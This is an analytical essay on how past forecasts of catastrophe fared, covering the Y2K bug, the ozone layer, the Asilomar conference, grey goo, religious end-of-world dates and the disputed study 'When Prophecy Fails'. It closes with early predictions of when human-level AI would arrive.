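| Year 2000 bug | Countries and firms that prepared little |
| Ozone loss | Models of the atmosphere without the treaty |
| Engineered bacteria | The years before and after regulators relaxed the rules |
| Television | Cities that got it early and cities that got it late |
| Coffee houses | Almost none |
| Self-copying nanomachines | None, since nobody has built them |
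| Biological disaster by 2020 | None that settles what caused the pandemic |

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was very expensive. They expected new systems to replace theirs before this caused trouble, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Subtracting or comparing two-digit years works only if both fall in the same century. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes a 104-year-old American woman who was invited to join an infant class in 1992. She was born in 1888, and subtracting 88 from 92 gives 4 instead of 104.

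Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept two-digit years and used a fixed rule to assign the century, for example by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Programs repaired this way fail again after the window ends, so one with this window would read 2020 as 1920.

Chips inside lifts, pipelines and power stations were more worrying, because nobody knew which ones used dates. According to a British government report that Thomas cites, there were about seven billion such systems in 1996, and around 5% failed tests.

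The press forecasts were frightening but often vague. Thomas recalls British newspapers warning of power cuts, failing water supplies and vanished bank records. A column in Project Syndicate's *Y2K Worries* asked whether readers should stock up on food "and simply hunker down". FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, a forecast so broad that hardly any outcome could have proved it wrong.

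Some forecasts were easier to check. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) had predicted from September 1999 that there would be few serious disruptions, if any. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers that November to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. The advice turned out to be needless. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had been publicly sceptical since 1999.

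Estimates of the cost vary widely. The American government estimated about $100 billion for the United States. The market research firm IDC estimated $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion for the world. The often-repeated world total of $500 billion came from a Newsweek journalist, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

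### What failed, and what would have failed

Computers went wrong in dozens of countries, mostly in small ways. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if a film had been rented for a hundred years. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Thomas also repeats a report of fifteen reactor shutdowns, though the Senate committee found no major problem anywhere.

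The most serious failure began in January 2000, when a computer system in nine British hospitals started to miscalculate pregnant women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some of those at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error went undetected for months until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

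Tests before 2000 showed that some machines would have failed without repairs. Engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant set the clocks forward in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. Chrysler tried the same at a car factory in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired.

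However, such faults were rare in embedded chips. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, and about three of those had a problem. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the estimate had fallen to 0.001% after analysis of test results. The forecasts of power grid failures had relied on a rate at least 2,000 times too high.

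### Countries that did little

Italy's official committee on the Y2K bug first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. Yet these countries entered 2000 about as smoothly as the United States and Britain. The press report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* quotes a banker who had worked on the problem as saying, "That question is plaguing all of us, although some people won't admit it."

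Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", which means repairing a system when it breaks, as they do with other bugs. Many American small businesses did this in effect, and few reported trouble. He also argues that the evidence was available in time. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and consultants expected about a third of all failures that year, but no critical system failed.

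He attributes the overspending to one-sided incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would take the blame if anything broke, while one who recommended checking everything risked little, because if nothing broke, people could credit the checks.

The people who did the repairs disagree. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, testified in early 2000 that he knew nobody working on the problem who doubted that they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure, according to Newsday. On this view, the countries that started late benefited from everyone else's work. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected the price to pass $4, but better automated tools cut it to a few cents. Late starters could also find out which chips were harmless without testing them again. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes the same argument about South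 Korea and Russia, which received patches written elsewhere.

Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many computers it had. The result was about $195 per line for the United States, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela. These figures understate the gap because Americans had been paying for repairs since the mid-1990s. IDC's total of $134 billion for American spending comes to nearly $780 per line.

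Quiggin has two replies to the argument that repairs made abroad protected countries that did little about Y2K. The first is that patches from abroad could not have saved anyone if engineers had to check every device. The second is that if borrowing repairs worked, Australia should have waited too. The first reply is strong for chips but weak for software, because one supplier's correction repairs every copy. The second may be right about Australia, but somebody had to write the tools and patches.

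Countries that did less in 1999 suffered little for it while others did a lot, which suggests that the heaviest spenders overspent. But the countries that did less may have benefited from the others' work, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody had done anything.

Both readings are partly right. The warning that payroll, banking and hospital systems would go wrong was a self-defeating forecast, because programmers found and fixed thousands of real faults. The warning that lifts, water and electricity would fail together was mostly unfounded. Thomas, who led work on the bug at the accounting firm Deloitte, accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat.

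Nobody knows how much of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted. IDC put the waste at $70 billion, or 22% of its estimate of world spending, Barton reported in The New Zealand Herald. The head of New Zealand's preparations objected that IDC had based this on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on computers. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin complains that there was almost no serious research on the costs and benefits, and says hardly anyone has changed their mind. The historian Zachary Loeb remarks in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024) that people often remember a successful response as a joke. They remember baseless alarms the same way, so the bug's reputation doesn't show whether the alarm was baseless or the response worked.

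### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

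ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged at the end, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists were much less sure how large the loss would be. The American National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and only 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The warning was right about the cause, but no model had predicted this loss, which was the worst effect, because the modellers had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

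Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs, and later banned them almost completely. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s and has declined since. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

All countries share one atmosphere, so none can show what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, and researchers have used models instead. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues assumed that CFC production would have kept growing by 3% a year. They found that two thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065, and that midsummer sun in cities such as Washington would have burned skin in about five minutes. In 2021 a British-led team calculated that the world would also have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, partly because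 CFCs are greenhouse gases and partly because ultraviolet light harms the plants that absorb carbon dioxide.

Growth of 3% a year would have multiplied production of ozone-depleting chemicals by ten between 1987 and 2065. It is hard to believe that growth would have lasted that long, because people would surely have demanded a ban much earlier, once they saw the harm to their skin. The models therefore exaggerate how much more damage the Montreal Protocol prevented than a later treaty would have. They are still good evidence that continued use would have done enormous damage, because the chemistry is well measured and chlorine in the atmosphere fell after production did. Ozone is a much clearer case of a self-defeating forecast than the year 2000 bug.

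### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

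The American government issued strict rules for genetic engineering research in 1976, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. From about 1979 regulators relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the research was safe. Human insulin from engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

Biologists have done millions of these experiments without a known outbreak since regulators relaxed the strict rules and the number of laboratories soared. If the rules had been containing a real danger, trouble should have followed. The fear was therefore probably unfounded for ordinary experiments, though this record is little guide to the risks of deliberate work on dangerous viruses. Counting Asilomar as a failed forecast would be unfair, since the scientists never predicted an epidemic. They said they could not rule one out, and they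 delayed their work fairly briefly to find out.

### Bill Joy and grey goo

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

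His best-known example was "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that consume everything to make more of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had described it in 1986 and calculated how fast it could grow. If a machine and all its copies each make a new copy every thousand seconds, there are about 69 billion (2³⁶) machines after ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth. The arithmetic is correct, but the machines could keep up this pace only if they never ran short of energy or the right materials.

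Joy thought a breakthrough that would make such machines possible was quite likely within twenty years. Nobody had built one by 2020, or by 2026, the latest date that Mullins's 30% margin allows. In 2004 Drexler himself and a colleague argued that nanotechnology did not need self-copying machines, and that making one able to live off its surroundings would be difficult and pointless except as a weapon. Researchers carried on against Joy's advice, so his advice does not explain why grey goo has not happened. His forecast of the date was wrong, but his claim about what such machines could do remains untested.

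### Rees's bet with Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted in the early 2000s that bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident with the same effect as an attack) would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him, with a few hundred dollars for charity at stake. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020, and could include people who needed hospital treatment.

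Covid easily met the numerical condition. Governments reported about two million deaths in the first half of 2021 alone. Rees wins only if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and investigators disagree about that. The FBI and the CIA lean towards a laboratory accident, while some other American agencies lean towards infection from animals. A World Health Organization panel concluded in 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the necessary data. The bet is therefore hard to settle, even though its date and threshold were fixed in advance.

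Even a clear loss for Rees would be weak evidence about the size of the danger. If the chance of such a disaster were 4% a year, which most people would find alarming, the chance of getting through the 18 years from 2003 to 2020 without one would still be 48% (0.96¹⁸).

### Coffee, television and other everyday alarms

Many alarms concern habits and morals, and people now mostly find them funny. Feifer (2018) recalls the bandleader John Philip Sousa's warning that phonographs would harm babies, and concludes that innovation is "always opposed but rarely stopped". That may be true, but an innovation that succeeds can still do the harm its opponents feared.

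algon33, in *The doomers were right*, a 2025 blog essay, argues that this happened often. The critics predicted real effects, and later generations, who grew up with different values, stopped minding them. Eighteenth-century moralists feared that novels would give young women romantic ideas about marriage, and hardly anyone now objects to marrying for love. The English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s said that the machines would ruin their trades. They were largely right, though their descendants enjoyed cheap cloth.

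In 1675 King Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close because people spread false reports about his government there, but he backed down within weeks. Customers did go on reading the news and criticising ministers, which most people in democracies now think is good. But people criticised kings in taverns too, so it's hard to say how much difference coffee made. A 1674 pamphlet in the name of London's women also complained, wrongly, that coffee made men impotent.

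Television is a weaker example for algon33's claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. American cities got television at different times, partly because the government stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, and this allows an unusually good test of its effects. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the test scores of hundreds of thousands of pupils from cities that got television early and late, and found that watching it before starting school did not lower scores and may have raised them slightly. In another study, Gentzkow found that television reduced election turnout, a loss that few people now blame on it.

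These school tests don't measure whether adults lost the patience for long books. The share of Americans who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, but nearly every home had a television decades earlier, so the internet is a likelier cause than television. Parents and teachers still complain about the decline, so people still care about it.

The essay usefully corrects the idea that such critics were always wrong. But algon33 picked the examples, and somebody else could pick warnings that proved unfounded, such as the 1980s claim that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children to Satanism.

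### The life cycle of an apocalypse

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor looks for a pattern in larger alarms. He argues that popular fear of technology ending civilisation began after the First World War. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that Britain would run out of coal, but the public took little notice. Since 1918 the feared cause has changed from new weapons in general to nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI.

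In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions and careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists spread this scenario without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the catastrophe and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the argument. Grey goo and engineered pandemics never got that far, partly because skilled activists chose other causes.

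Landau-Taylor's description of how caveats get lost is convincing, and readers of *AI 2027* lost its caveats in this way. His figure of twenty or thirty years is less convincing, because he gives no rule for when a fear begins or ends. Fear of nuclear war is about eighty years old, and he can fit it into his pattern only by counting fallout and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, as separate apocalypses.

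He also treats problems that people solved as evidence that the alarms were wrong. He writes that the "normal operation of industry" could deal with pollution, but a few sentences later notes that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. He mentions that manufacturers replaced CFCs but leaves out the treaty that required this. Many people lost interest in the ozone layer because governments had dealt with the problem.

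Some of his refutations are weaker than he suggests. He argues against nuclear winter by citing smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 that cleared from the stratosphere faster than models predicted. The scientists who tracked the smoke did find this, but they also found that sunlight heated the soot and lifted the smoke from about 12 to 23 kilometres, which is part of how nuclear winter is supposed to work.

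The first alarm on Landau-Taylor's list was partly right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that bombing from the air would wipe out European civilisation in the next great war. Landau-Taylor credits such forecasters with foreseeing the bombing of cities, but points out that civilisation survived and that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Still, a reader who took Baldwin seriously would have been better prepared for 1940 than one who dismissed him.

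## Religious dates for the end of the world

A forecast that the world will end on a particular day is easier to score than a warning about computers or ozone, because its failure is obvious the next day. Historians have worked out how preachers arrived at such dates and what their followers did after the dates passed. Psychologists joined one group to observe its members as they waited for the end, and economists tested how firmly members of another group believed by offering them money.

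### William Miller's arithmetic

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, began lecturing about Christ's return in 1831. He started from a verse in the Book of Daniel: "Unto two thousand and three hundred days; then shall the sanctuary be cleansed." Miller took the cleansing to mean that Christ would return and purify the earth with fire, and he read each day as a year, following an old Protestant convention.

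He still needed a starting point. Daniel's next chapter mentions a period of seventy weeks that begins with an order to rebuild Jerusalem. Miller dated the order to 457 BC, when a Persian king sent the priest Ezra there. Seventy weeks are 490 days, or 490 years by the same convention, and this gave him a way to check the date:

490 − 457 = 33, the year in which he believed the crucifixion took place

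2,300 − 457 = 1843, the year of Christ's return

Miller also reached 1843 from other biblical numbers, by counting 1,335 years from AD 508 and 2,520 years from 677 BC. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because he chose the starting events himself. The Bible contains many numbers and ancient history many events, so a patient reader could find several pairs that give almost any chosen year.

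Miller also miscounted the years. There was no year zero, so 2,300 years from 457 BC end in 1844. With this correction his check fails, because the 490 years end in AD 34. To fix this, some of his successors moved the crucifixion to AD 31, halfway through the last of the seventy "weeks".

Starting in 1840, Joshua Himes, a Boston minister, used newspapers, printed charts and an enormous tent to turn Miller's lectures into a national movement. Historians usually estimate that it had 50,000 to 100,000 committed followers, or between one in 400 and one in 200 Americans. Many more people read the papers or heard the sermons.

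Under pressure to be more exact, Miller said that Christ would come between March 21, 1843 and March 21, 1844. When that year ended, he admitted his error but still expected Christ soon. In August 1844 another preacher, Samuel Snow, corrected Miller's calculation for the missing year zero and predicted that Christ would come on October 22. By his reckoning, that was the Day of Atonement, when the high priest of ancient Israel had cleansed the sanctuary. The new date excited people more than the old one. Some farmers left their crops in the fields, and Miller accepted the date about two weeks beforehand.

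After October 22, most of the followers drifted away. Some of the rest set new dates, in 1845, 1846 and on into the 1850s. A third, much smaller group concluded that the date was right but that they had expected the wrong event. Hiram Edson, a farmer, decided the next morning that the sanctuary was in heaven and that Christ had entered its inner room on the predicted day, which nobody could check. Believers in Edson's explanation founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863 with about 3,500 members, and it now has more than 22 million. The church teaches that Christ will return soon but sets no date.

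### Harold Camping's dates

Harold Camping, a retired civil engineer, ran Family Radio, a network of about 65 American Christian stations. According to CDAMM's *Harold Camping*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, he spent decades deriving a timeline of history from the Bible. In 1992 he announced that Christ would probably return between September 15 and 28, 1994. He titled his book on the subject *1994?*, but on air he said he was 99.9% certain. As the days passed, he suggested later dates in that period, then told listeners that the delay might be a test of their faith. Donations fell slightly, and the network recovered.

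His next date was May 21, 2011. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and added 7,000 years, reasoning that God had given Noah seven days' warning and that a day is like a thousand years to God. (Unlike Miller, he allowed for the missing year zero.) He also counted 722,500 days from the crucifixion to that date, which is the square of 5 × 10 × 17, three numbers that he thought stood for atonement, completeness and heaven. His third calculation started from May 21, 1988, when he believed a 23-year period of suffering before the end had begun. CDAMM points out that his own church had asked him to stop teaching Sunday school that month.

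Camping expected a rapture, in which Christ lifts true believers to heaven, and earthquakes that would start at 6 p.m. local time near the international date line and move west through the time zones. Everyone left behind would suffer for five months, and God would destroy the universe on October 21. Family Radio spent $5 million to $10 million on billboards and missionary work. Some listeners gave up their jobs. Discover Magazine's *The May 21 Non-Apocalypse* quotes a radio interview with a 27-year-old woman who had planned to go to medical school, but she and her husband quit their jobs to spend the remaining time with their baby daughter.

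On May 22 Camping was "flabbergasted". Within days he said that the judgment had been spiritual and that the visible end would still come in October. He had a stroke in June, which left his followers without a leader when the October date passed too. One teacher, Chris McCann, then proposed a date in March 2012. Camping privately called people who proposed new dates "spiritual gangsters". Camping gave up setting dates that March. "We humbly acknowledge we were wrong about the timing," he wrote in a letter quoted in *Harold Camping apologizes end world predictions* (Ryssdal, 2012).

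Camping's followers therefore went through the same reactions as Miller's, but faster. This time the failure nearly ruined the organisation. Donations collapsed, and Family Radio had to sell its New York station. One reason may be that Camping named a specific day in 2011 and spent the organisation's money on the prediction, whereas for 1994 he gave a range of dates and put a question mark in his book's title.

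### The rapture date of September 2025

The next widely shared date came from Joshua Mhlakela, a South African who said Jesus had told him in a 2018 dream that he would come on September 23 and 24, 2025. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) reports that the prediction spread on TikTok and that Mhlakela also said there would be no football World Cup in 2026. The tournament went ahead. The Queen Zone's *The Rapture That Never Came* reports more than 300,000 related videos. That figure is a poor measure of how many people believed him, since it presumably includes videos joking about the prediction.

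After the September date passed, Mhlakela's supporters argued that Jesus used the Julian calendar, which runs thirteen days behind the modern one, and moved the date to October 6 and 7. According to Patheos' *When the Rapture Didn't Happen*, they then switched to another ancient calendar, which gave October 16 and 17. They revised the date twice in less than a month, whereas Miller's movement took seven months to get from its first deadline to its last.

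### What *When Prophecy Fails* reported

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed she was receiving messages from extraterrestrials, one of whom was Jesus. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State's student health centre, and his wife Lillian.

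Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about the prediction in a newspaper and saw a chance to test a theory. They expected failure to make believers more eager to win converts if five conditions held:

- The believers were deeply convinced, and the belief affected how they lived.
- They had done things for it that were hard to undo, such as giving up a job.
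- The belief was specific enough for events to refute it.
- Events did refute it, and the believers recognised this.
- Each believer had the support of other believers.

Festinger reasoned that such people could neither deny the failure nor easily abandon the belief. If they persuaded others, the growing agreement would make the belief feel true again. He named the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs *cognitive dissonance*.

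The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that members had shown little interest in recruiting before the date and had turned most reporters away. The saucers did not arrive on the night of December 20. Before dawn, Martin said she had received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. In effect, she claimed to have made a self-defeating forecast, like the successful warning about the ozone layer. The members began telephoning newspapers and invited the public to hear them sing carols on Christmas Eve. The book became the standard evidence that people believe more strongly after a prophecy fails.

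### What the researchers' notes showed

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, the political scientist Thomas Kelly (2025) compares the book with UFO magazines of the time and with Festinger's newly unsealed papers. He concludes that its main claims are false and that the psychologists knew it.

His evidence that the group was recruiting before December is strong. In April and May 1954, Martin received messages telling her to spread the news. The book states that apparently no editor published Laughead's first letter about the flood, but a magazine printed it in September and printed a second letter in October. Laughead and Martin were also planning a book of her teachings. The researchers' own notes describe Laughead pressing five teenage boys to accept that they were among only 144,000 people who would be saved, a number he called "pretty select".

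The book also treats two similar visits differently. A man selling cemetery plots came in early December and got more than an hour of Martin's teaching, and the psychologists counted his visit as part of a period of little recruitment. An air force sergeant came on December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, and got an hour and a half. The psychologists used his visit to illustrate the growing effort to convert people.

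The interference was worse than the book admitted. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and believed he had a high spiritual rank. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement. Another observer, Liz Williams, told the Laugheads a shining man had rescued her from a flood in a dream, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams also invented messages from space. When a university psychologist visited the Laugheads' home on a child welfare inquiry, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop. This only offended the psychologist, but a university administrator who knew about the study then told her to drop the inquiry.

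The researcher Riecken's part in the crucial night matters most for the theory, because the two best pieces of evidence for renewed faith, Laughead's speech and Martin's message about the cancelled flood, were both responses to his performance. After the saucers failed to come, Riecken pressed the members to admit it and mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation. He went outside, told Laughead that his own faith was weakening and asked for help. Laughead replied passionately that he had given up just about everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing, and the message followed.

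Kelly is less convincing on whether Martin and the Laugheads gave up their belief. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", which sounds more like rewriting the past than confessing an error. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Edson had said something similar in 1844. Kelly found no record that either Laughead formally recanted. His better evidence is their silence. Martin taught for decades as Sister Thedra, and her followers filled 24 volumes with her teachings, but the volumes contain no defence of the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it.

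The charge that the psychologists knowingly published falsehoods is also only partly proved. They certainly left out their own influence and the recruiting they had recorded. A year later, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely", although according to the earlier book, only eight of the 33 people at the Michigan meetings were heavily committed members. But Riecken took Laughead's speech as confirmation of the theory, even though Riecken himself had prompted it, which suggests that he believed his own conclusion.

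Other scholars have defended parts of the original account. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow, and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to belief in UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies that they held such beliefs before they met, and that the psychologists' own standard was belief in the specific prophecy. By that standard Kelly is right. Similarly, the fact that Miller's followers remained Christians after his prediction failed in 1844 does not show that they still believed it.

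The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the theory of cognitive dissonance in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that it never predicted that stronger belief would always follow a failed prophecy or last forever, and that thousands of later experiments have tested it in other ways. In one from 1975, Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who accepted it as genuine then expressed stronger belief that he was. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't support the book's description of the faith of Martin and the Laugheads after the failure as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

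### Do failed prophecies kill movements?

Many scholars of religion have accepted that movements usually survive a failed prophecy, even if they doubt that members respond by recruiting. They usually explain this survival by saying that a religious group rests on many beliefs and friendships, not on one date. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the most common outcome is that the group ends. He attributes the impression that groups survive to a selection effect, because a group that broke up within weeks leaves few members for a sociologist to interview ten years later.

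He also rechecked groups that other scholars had listed as survivors. J. Gordon Melton's influential 1985 article gave five examples. According to Kelly, two of those groups, including Martin's, fell apart at once, a third lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what became of a fourth. A later review by Lorne Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor, although according to Dawson's own source it no longer existed.

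Field studies since 1956 have mostly failed to find the burst of recruiting that Festinger and his colleagues described. A Baha'i splinter group that had predicted a catastrophe lost members and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their dates failed, including one in 1975, but they still have millions of members. In a 1962 study of an American Pentecostal group, researchers reported that most members came out of their shelters with their faith intact and decided that God had been testing them, but didn't try to convert anyone. Kelly goes too far in citing this study as showing no lasting conviction as well as no recruiting.

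Kelly's argument is persuasive for small groups that depend on one person's revelations. He accepts that groups fare better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible, which fits the cases here. When the prophecies failed, Miller's followers could conclude that he had misread a book they still trusted, but Martin's had no other authority to rely on.

How often movements survive also depends on what counts as survival. The Adventist church of 1863 was less than a tenth the size of the Millerite movement of 1844, so the Millerites died out if survival means keeping most members, but did very well if one successful offshoot is enough. Neither definition supports the popular idea that failure generally makes a movement stronger.

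### Five dollars now or $500 later

Followers may say the world is about to end without fully believing it, because they enjoy the company, fear the preacher's disapproval or hope that saying so will save them. An ordinary wager like Simon's with Ehrlich can't test their belief, because anyone who bets on the end of the world can't collect if they win. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by offering Camping's followers a choice between money before May 21, 2011 and more money after it.

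The economists recruited 23 members of Family Radio's audience and 29 Seventh-day Adventists, according to Religioscope's *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs* (2013). The Adventists made a good comparison group because they also take the Bible seriously and expect Christ's return, but did not accept Camping's date. Each person chose between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later, after the predicted rapture.

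Most of the Adventists were willing to wait for a moderately larger payment, as people in such experiments usually are. Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when they could have waited for $500.

Someone who cares only about the expected amount of money will choose $5 now over $500 later only if they think the chance of being able to collect and use the $500 is below 1% (5 ÷ 500). On this reading, the followers were more than 99% sure of the date. Augenblick and colleagues conclude that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere, and that changing the price made no difference.

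Other explanations are possible but weaker. Camping's followers may have trusted university researchers less than the Adventists did, and so doubted that the later payment would arrive. But they would have needed to be almost certain of being cheated. They may also have thought accepting the $500 was a sin, since it meant planning for a world that God had promised to end. The experiment can't fully rule this out. People who think they could lose eternal life by showing doubt might refuse any sum, even with considerable private doubt. Refusing would then show a sincere fear of God, but not 99% confidence in the date.

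The groups were small, but the difference between them was so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear how well the 23 people represent Camping's audience. People willing to take part in a study about the date were probably among the more committed, and many listeners presumably tuned in for the hymns.

If the 99% reading is right, the followers were as badly calibrated as Camping, who had been 99.9% certain about 1994. The experiment also makes it harder to dismiss such believers as frauds or hypocrites. But their sincerity was not evidence that the forecast was true, nor is the sincerity of forecasters of famine or technology who stake their careers on a date.

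### What secular forecasts share with them

Miller and Camping took their dates from the Bible, and Martin and Mhlakela took theirs from messages that only they received. None of them described a process that other people could measure as the date approached. Camping pointed to signs that the end was near, such as more divorce and less respect for the Sabbath, but he had no way to calculate what level of divorce would signal the end of the world, or when it would be reached.

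| Forecast | Source of the date | What others could measure beforehand | After the date passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, 1843–44 | Numbers in Daniel | Nothing | Moved to October 1844 |
| Martin, 1954 | Messages from space | Nothing | Flood "called off" |
| Camping, May 2011 | Numbers in the Bible | Nothing | Moved to October 2011 |
| Mhlakela, 2025 | A dream | Nothing | Supporters moved it twice |
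| Ehrlich, famine in the 1970s | Population and food supply | Harvests and death rates | Moved to the 1980s |
| Uber's air taxis, 2023 | Company plans | Test flights and safety approvals | Moved, several times |

Some secular forecasters, including Ehrlich and Kurzweil, have moved their dates as readily as preachers, and for some of the same reasons. Von Foerster's formula, like Miller's arithmetic, used numbers that fitted the past to produce an exact date, predicting infinite population in November 2026. A failed secular forecast can also be reinterpreted, as when Leyden argued that the main trends of "The Long Boom" had continued.

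The main difference between the religious and secular forecasts is that people could test the secular ones before their dates arrived. India's harvests in the early 1970s gave people reason to doubt Ehrlich, and population counts show that von Foerster's curve went wrong decades before 2026. Miller's readers had no such warning on October 21, 1844. A changed date alone is therefore a poor reason to class a forecast about AI or anything else with Miller's. It matters more whether new measurements led to the new date. Snow's revision corrected a real mistake in Miller's arithmetic, but the answer was still wrong because nothing connected the 2,300 years with the end of the world.

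## How forecasts about AI have fared

Like Miller and Camping, the first people to predict when artificial intelligence would reach human level had nothing to measure as the dates approached. Forecasters can now predict test scores and sales figures instead, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed.

### The early promises

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person by 1978 at the latest, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

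These forecasts failed badly. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years later than forecast. In 1996 a program proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years. That may satisfy the forecast about theorems, but 28 years late. Simon's forecast about work was due in 1985, or 1991 with Mullins's 30% margin, and no machine in 1991 could do most people's jobs.

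Muehlhauser concluded in a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy that AI researchers have promised human-level machines within a few years less consistently than people often claim when they cite these quotations. Most of the hype about human-level AI dates from 1956 to about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job. Even in the early period, Simon and Minsky were not typical. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, most of them expected adult human-level intelligence to take at least fifty years.

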